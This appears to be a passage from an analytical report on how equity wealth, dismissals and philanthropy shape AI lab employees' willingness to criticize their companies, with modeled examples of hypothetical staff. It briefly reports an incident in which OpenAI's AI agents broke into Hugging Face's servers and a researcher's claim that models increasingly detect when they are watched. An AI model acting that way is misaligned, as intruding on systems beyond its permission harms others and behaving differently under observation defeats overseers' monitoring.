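### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on October 1, 2026. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026).

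OpenAI said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few details. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

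The researchers disagreed in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which the company's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from what he shared. He believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) treats the central question as whether OpenAI punished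 the researchers for being outspoken or for breaking its rules.

Both could be true, since an employer can enforce a rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. The best test would be how OpenAI treated less outspoken employees who handled information the same way, but nobody has published that comparison.

Even if the researchers' account is correct, California's SB 53 might not cover conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR, because it is neither a public authority nor part of the company.

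None of the three has said what equity they held. They would normally have lost any unvested equity when they were dismissed. The dismissals may have a larger effect on their colleagues. The three wrote that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had weakened a culture of open disagreement.

Suppose staff raise their estimate of the chance of being dismissed for speaking out from 25 to 50 percent. Lea, who has $10 million in savings, $10 million in vested shares she would keep and $10 million in unvested shares, would then need a B of 0.20 instead of 0.10. A recent hire at OpenAI with the same holdings as Karim would need 0.69 instead of 0.35. Dismissing a few critics therefore increases caution most among people who haven't yet sold much equity.

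### The $25 million that Greg Brockman did not give

Employees have also pressured management without going to the press. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna promised $50 million to Leading the Future, according to the group. The Brockmans paid the first $25 million. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and it campaigns against candidates who favor stricter AI regulation.

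At a tense meeting in May 2026, OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about its links to the super PAC Leading the Future, according to one employee who spoke to Transformer for *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1, OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the group. By July, seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC that supports tighter safety rules, Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. Super PACs must disclose their donors, so these employees were opposing their own president on the public record.

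At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages and credited the staff with his decision.

The order of events fits that explanation, but employees weren't the only people complaining. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) attributes the reversal to an intense general backlash. The Hugging Face incident had also made opposition to safety rules harder to defend. Staff pressure probably contributed, because Brockman announced his decision to the staff and a president has to work with the people he has angered. The pressure came too late to affect the first payment. 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營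 安全承諾遭質疑*, a Chinese-language summary of a Reuters report, treats that payment as the only completed donation.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) also reports employees' claims that they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomed internal debate but that its positions followed from how quickly its technology was advancing. Both accounts are self-interested, since employees benefit from claiming credit and executives from denying that they gave in.

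### Unnamed sources and a letter to former colleagues

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people. They said many employees of the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Employees with direct knowledge said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

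OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if it was costly, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

The article appeared on November 24, less than eight weeks after the dismissals at OpenAI and five days after Anthropic's listing. People who describe unreleased products usually ask for anonymity because their contracts forbid such disclosures, so the timing alone doesn't show that fear led critics to withhold their names. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies, and Mills doesn't say how many were employees or how much equity they had.

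The report didn't visibly hurt Anthropic's shareholders. The shares closed near the listing price the next day and rose by about a third over the following week. Investors may have already known about such fears, or welcomed the claim that the models were so powerful. This is mildly reassuring for an employee who worries that a safety warning will lower the value of her shares.

Shaya Zarkesh published his criticism under his own name two days after Mills's article. He had joined Anthropic in October 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team and resigned about three months before he wrote. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that the company has sped up the race to build powerful AI and that its hostile view of competitors and China has made cooperation harder. He also credits it for its safety research and for slowing some of its own work.

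He explains his earlier silence without mentioning money. He writes that Anthropic's staff justify staying ahead by saying that less trustworthy companies would otherwise lead. Employees who come to think better of those competitors then have to think worse of their own work, which is painful for people who see themselves as altruists. He had begun to doubt the company before he left, but he recognized the extent of his "motivated reasoning" only afterwards, during hundreds of conversations with outsiders.

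Researchers who study organizational identification have found something similar. In the earlier model, his membership kept B low, and more savings would not have raised it while he stayed. Savings could have helped him leave, and leaving changed his mind.

His explanation may be incomplete, because equity gives people another, less flattering reason to believe that their company is good for the world. Zarkesh's letter doesn't mention his holdings. On a standard four-year schedule, a little under half of his first grant would have vested, and Anthropic's value has multiplied since he joined. If he kept those shares, the lock-up still prevented him from selling most of them when he published.

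### What each critic is known to have risked

| Who | When they spoke | Equity | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google | May 2023, after leaving | Not public; sold his company to Google in 2013 | Salary |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024, on leaving | Not public | Salary and normally unvested equity |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | 2024, after leaving | About $1.7 million vested, some 85% of his family's wealth | Expected to lose all of it; OpenAI withdrew the threat |
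| Four unnamed OpenAI employees | June 2024, while employed | Not public | Nothing known |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026, on leaving | None vested at Anthropic; some in OpenAI | His whole Anthropic grant |
| Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, Anthropic | September 2026, while employed | Not public | Nothing known |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI | 2026, before and after their dismissal | Not public | Their jobs and normally unvested equity; the reason is disputed |
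| More than two dozen sources on Anthropic and OpenAI | November 2026, anonymously | Not public | Nothing known |
| Shaya Zarkesh, Anthropic | November 2026, three months after leaving | Not public | Salary and normally unvested equity |

Most insiders who gave something up did so by resigning. Only Kokotajlo is known to have put vested equity at risk specifically to keep his freedom to speak, and he had little other wealth.

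### Wealth, scarce skills, culture and alarm

Secure wealth may have helped some of these lab insiders speak out, but each case can be explained without it. If it were the main reason, the wealthiest staff should be the most outspoken. Hinton fits that pattern, though he resigned before speaking out. Kokotajlo doesn't, and Coxon had not been at Anthropic long enough to earn any equity there. The others' holdings are unknown.

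Google's AI researchers can normally sell shares as soon as they vest, whereas staff at OpenAI and Anthropic spent years waiting for tender offers. Comparing the companies is a rough test of whether wealth makes insiders more willing to speak out. Mills notes that researchers, particularly from Google, have resigned over safety after years of work, "presumably" once their stock had vested, which is some evidence that it does. But most of the public criticism before 2026 concerned OpenAI, according to Nolan, so being able to sell shares cannot be the only factor.

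Insiders' scarce skills, rather than their wealth, could plausibly explain why they speak out. Curi reports that competition for the best researchers has driven pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that an OpenAI investor thinks chief executives must take safety seriously to keep these researchers. A company that fears losing them has a reason to tolerate what they say and to act on it.

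OpenAI's staff used this power in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Microsoft promised jobs to anyone who left, and the threat of a brain drain ended the dispute, according to Fortune (2023). The case fits Hirschman's argument, since the staff's ability to leave easily made them hard to ignore. But they used their power to restore a chief executive whose removal had put a large tender offer in doubt. Employees can use bargaining power to push for a safer company or a more valuable one.

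It is hard to tell whether skill or wealth makes insiders more willing to speak out. Favorable vesting schedules are among the perks Curi lists, so the researchers a company most needs to keep may also acquire secure wealth soonest. Comparing two groups would help. Anthropic's earliest administrative staff may be very rich but are easier to replace, while a newly hired star researcher is hard to replace but has little vested equity. All the named critics in the table did technical or policy research, which suggests that skill matters more than wealth, although researchers also see more of the danger and journalists are more likely to quote them.

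OpenAI dismissed three researchers whose skills other labs would want, which shows the limits of bargaining power. Scarce skills protect a researcher's income much better than her position at a particular company, because she can find another job more easily than she can make her employer keep her. Scarcity seems to better explain why companies listen to their researchers than why a given researcher decides to speak out.

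Many AI companies began as research labs that valued open argument, and they let staff post about their work and their rivals with few restrictions. That may be why Hubinger and Marks could write as they did, and why OpenAI staff could challenge Lehane in a meeting. A permissive culture lowers the chance of retaliation for rich and poor employees alike, and it attracts people who expect to be heard. But four signatories stayed anonymous in 2024, which suggests that OpenAI's culture had not reassured everyone even before the dismissals.

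Growing alarm explains the timing best. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and the pacing statement appeared the same month. By September, Pachocki was warning that AI capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor them. His colleague Daniel Selsam said models could increasingly detect when people were watching them. That autumn's critics included a recent hire, team leaders and a former employee of nearly two years' standing, as one would expect if events had raised B for everyone.

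However, researchers were already giving high estimates of the danger years earlier. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent, yet few of them spoke out. An actual break-in may move people more than a probability does, partly because it gives them something specific to talk about. But the staff's wealth was rising quickly during these months along with their alarm, so we can't tell from the increase in criticism during 2026 alone which of the two caused it.

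### The missing count of people who stayed silent

To measure the effect of wealth, a researcher would need to know how many rich and less rich employees had the same worries, and what share of each group spoke out. There are so few named critics that even a small change in the assumptions affects the result.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at its listing, and by one outside estimate about 600 of them had more than $100 million each. This section counts Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Zarkesh as the company's four critics and treats the two who left as current staff. Coxon had no vested equity and belongs in the less wealthy group, but it is unknown which group the other three belong in.

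| Critics with more than $100 million | Rate among the richest 600 | Rate among the other 4,700 | Apparent effect of great wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 in 1,175 | Makes people quieter |
| One | 1 in 600 | 1 in 1,567 | 2.6 times as likely to speak |
| Two | 1 in 300 | 1 in 2,350 | 7.8 times as likely to speak |

Details of one person's investments would reverse the conclusion. Information about the 24 or more anonymous sources, or about critics whom no journalist noticed, could change it again.

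Employees may also stay silent for several reasons. Some presumably think their company is doing the right thing. Others may have objected privately and been satisfied with the answer, or may be waiting until they can sell their shares. Zarkesh remarks that few people leave Anthropic, which could reflect contentment, unvested shares or the kind of shared belief that he noticed only from outside. An anonymous survey could cover employees' concerns, whether they had voiced them, and roughly how much vested and unvested equity they held. Repeating it after the large release of shares that follows Anthropic's 2026 results would show whether the same people became more outspoken once they could sell.

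## AI lab wealth as funding for safety work and advocacy

An AI lab employee who doesn't want to criticize her company herself can pay other people to do it. The critics she funds may own no shares in the company and so have less to lose. Her money could also support safety research or candidates who favor regulation. Anthropic's founders and staff have promised very large sums to good causes, but most of that money has not yet reached recipients.

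### Pledges, matched gifts and company money

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Dario Amodei explained why in a January 2026 essay, in which he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", according to Sataua's *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). The pledges were worth $112 billion at the listing price. But Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the pledges are voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. A founder can also give away 98 percent of his shares and still help direct the group's 50.1 percent of the vote, so he can keep the pledge and lose little control.

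About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a separate donation program. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee gives, and one for every share a newer employee gives. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion at $95 a share. If those are the only two matching rates, about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher one. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match, as Weinberg notes in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

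Many donors will probably use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that grants the money to other charities at the donor's suggestion. Donors get the tax deduction when they pay in, and they can't take the money back.

| Channel | How binding it is | What it can pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | Not legally binding | Whatever the founders choose |
| Matched employee gift | Final once the charity has the shares | Charities |
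| Donor-advised fund | The donor can't withdraw the money, but no law sets a deadline for passing it on | Charities, including watchdogs and legal aid groups, but not candidates |
| Direct grant | Final once paid, though a donor may drop later installments | Almost anything, including a critic's legal fees |
| Political donation | Final once paid | Candidates, parties and super PACs |

Anthropic has also put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. This is company money, so it doesn't show what insiders do with their own, and the company says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that about a fifth of its shares will serve public-benefit purposes, but on the figures above, slightly more than half of those shares would come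 from insiders. About 85 percent of the insiders' part depends on the founders' revocable pledges.

### When the money might arrive

The lock-up covers gifts as well as sales, so many employees can't donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The founders may have to wait until November. Large donations may not follow even then. Pollard quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Adam Nash expects young AI staff to give faster than earlier generations did, though his company, the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, would benefit if they did.

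The amount also depends on the share price. Canelakes calculates that the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the match were worth a total of about $136 billion at the listing price of $83 and $156 billion at $95. At the December 2 closing price of $111.78, the same shares would be worth about $184 billion. A safety group that relied on this money would have more to spend while Anthropic prospered and less after a crash. It might reduce its own income by campaigning successfully for rules that hurt the company's profits.

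Safety groups have lost promised money before. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, left many grants unpaid. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the causes where money does the most good, and it has many supporters at Anthropic.)

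### Gifts that insiders have made

Most of the documented gifts are political because candidates and super PACs have to name their donors and American charities generally don't. A donor-advised fund can hide a donor's name even from the group that receives the money. Lab staff may therefore be paying for much more safety research than the public record shows.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Known by |
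|---|---|---|---|
| Seven OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance, which supports tighter AI rules | More than $215,000 | July 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | A super PAC that favors AI regulation | $1 million | July 2026 |
| Four or five Anthropic employees | Public First, which campaigns for AI safeguards | $1.26 million or $2.2 million | September 2026 |
| Anthropic employees | Massachusetts candidates and political committees | More than $64,000 | October 2026 |
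| Tom Brown, Anthropic co-founder | Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC | $250,000 | October 2026 |

Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026) reports Amodei's gift. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), an automated comparison of 13 outlets' coverage, found that the outlets disagreed about the number of donors and the total given, which may include Amodei's $1 million.

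Beale (2026) reports in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* that the donations came while the state's lawmakers were considering AI safety rules. State law caps individual donations at $1,000 per candidate per year, so being a multimillionaire helps much less there than with super PACs.

Brown's donation doesn't seem to be about safety. Shultz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* that Brown's turn to Republican causes coincided with Anthropic's attempts to win over the Trump administration.

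Leaving Brown out, these gifts come to between $1.5 million and $3.5 million. The largest known political gift from an AI lab insider so far is the $25 million that Greg Brockman and his wife paid to Leading the Future, half of what they had promised, and it has worked against regulation. Rozen's *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI executives were calling for federal safety rules while the group was spending millions to elect opponents of such restrictions.

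Advocates of regulation have other donors. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individuals spent $48 million on the 2026 elections. The total includes donations from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI researcher, but Curi doesn't say how much came from lab staff as a whole. Guardrails Alliance, which describes its backers as tech workers, had raised $11.7 million. Known gifts from seven OpenAI employees made up less than 2 percent of that.

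Clear cases of lab staff paying for watchdogs or for whistleblowers' lawyers are harder to find. The Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig worked for free as the lawyer for the former OpenAI employees behind the June 2024 letter. Some former insiders have contributed labor rather than money. Steven Adler, once a safety researcher at OpenAI, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. How much of his own money he put into it isn't public.

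The best-known fortune from AI shares that supports safety research belongs to investors rather than staff. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested early in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna fund Coefficient Giving. Since 2014 it has directed more than $8 billion to causes including AI safety, global health and animal welfare, though Pollard doesn't say how much went to AI safety.

### How a pledge changes the cost of speaking

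An employee who gives her shares to causes she cares about may still want the share price to stay high, which could discourage her from criticizing the company even though she no longer profits from the shares herself.

Jana, the early hire at Anthropic, holds $225 million in vested shares and $20 million in unvested ones. If she pledged $50 million of the vested shares and the company matched them three to one, the causes would stand to receive $200 million. The table shows what a 10 percent fall in the share price would cost.

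| Who loses | Without the pledge | With the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Jana | $24.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Her causes | Nothing | $20 million |
| Total | $24.5 million | $39.5 million |

The pledge reduces Jana's own loss if the share price falls, but it increases the combined loss to Jana and the causes, because the causes also lose matching money.

A strong commitment to giving can also undo the effect of wealth in the earlier model. Even if an extra million matters little to Jana, it may matter a great deal to a charity. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that its top recommendations save a life for several thousand dollars. At $5,000 a life, the $20 million that Jana's causes would lose could have saved 4,000 people. If she thinks the last million does nearly as much good as the first, her utility function is close to a straight line, and her savings do little to make the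 loss easier to accept.

The same concern for others could push her to speak. If she believes her company may cause a catastrophe, preventing it would outweigh any plausible loss to charity. The loss may also be smaller than she fears. A 2.8 percent fall in the share price, the average after a whistleblowing announcement, would cost her causes $5.6 million. And if investors overpaid for shares because they didn't know about a problem, a charity that sold at that price would have gained at their expense.

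It also matters whether the pledged shares have been transferred. While Jana can still change her mind, she owns the shares and has the same personal reasons for caution as before. Once a charity holds them, her employer can't take them by dismissing her. Unvested shares are easier to lose. Karim, the recent hire with $6 million unvested, might plan to give half of it away with a one-to-one match. Dismissal would then cost him the $3 million he meant to keep and cost his causes $6 million, including the match.

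Moskovitz and Tuna went beyond a pledge and moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. The transfer answers the charge that they promote Anthropic to enrich themselves, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise.

### Giving as dissent or as a substitute for it

Some employees' donations clearly oppose a company leader's politics. OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores and groups backing him. Bores, a New York congressional candidate, supported state AI safety laws, and Brockman wanted him to lose. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, contrast these employees with Anthropic's staff, whose donations aligned with those of their executives.

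An Anthropic engineer who donates to Public First is supporting her employer's policy, since Anthropic has given $40 million this year to an affiliated group, Public First Action. She risks no more than the Anthropic staff who signed the pacing statement alongside Amodei. The same gift to a pro-regulation group can be dissent when it comes from an employee of another lab.

Donors told Curi that they mainly feared industry spending would silence candidates on AI. Someone could take part in politics for that reason without wanting to change their own company.

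Whether donating can replace speaking out depends on what the donor knows. A watchdog group can criticize a published safety report, but it can't reveal an alarming internal test it has never seen. If an employee who saw such a test gave the group $1 million instead of describing it, the public still wouldn't know the result, and she might also feel that she had done her part. Someone with no inside information may achieve more by donating than by speaking out, since $1 million would pay five researchers $200,000 each for a year.

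Rich insiders could also make it safer for poorer ones to speak. Karim would lose 1.39 units of utility if Anthropic dismissed him and he forfeited his unvested shares. If Jana promised to pay him $2 million if that happened, his loss would fall to 0.69. With a 25 percent chance of dismissal, the minimum B at which he would speak would then fall from 0.35 to 0.17. Paying him would reduce Jana's utility by less than 0.01. A fund that made such payments would work like the unemployment insurance that encouraged safety complaints, but it would pay enough to matter to people with valuable equity grants. It would be most useful to employees who already have something to reveal.

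### Whether recipients can criticize their donors

A safety group that takes money from Anthropic's staff may hesitate to criticize Anthropic. Crozier (2026) makes a related charge in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, that the company's allies back supposedly independent organizations warning about AI. Coefficient Giving is an obvious target for such suspicion because its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

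The share price alone gives recipients little reason to keep quiet. Suppose a group gets half of its $10 million budget from Anthropic employees. If its criticism lowered the price by 2.8 percent and donors cut their gifts in proportion, the group would lose $140,000, but it would lose $5 million if the criticism offended those donors enough that they stopped giving.

At least one group that received money linked to Anthropic has publicly criticized the company. The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety signed a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build the technology it warns about. The center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), called the attempt "reckless". Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had given the center grants in 2022 and 2023. But the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised a competitor,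 Elon Musk's xAI.

Other allies broke with Anthropic at about the same time. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) quotes Adler as saying that the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that it was trying to make AI companies compete on safety. So some people in the field feel free to criticize a likely funder, but a small group that has already hired staff expecting a grant may not.

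Grantees could more easily risk displeasing one donor if they had several independent funders. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in July that there was "a great deal of room for other organizations" and that he didn't expect Coefficient to dominate overwhelmingly. But new donors from Anthropic would not add much independence if they share the same employer, friends and views about which criticism is fair.

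The large release of shares in spring 2027 will let researchers test for donor influence. They could compare how often safety groups criticize Anthropic and its competitors before and after the money arrives, and check whether the groups that receive the most from Anthropic's staff change more than the others. Anonymous gifts would make this difficult unless the groups voluntarily disclosed their donors.
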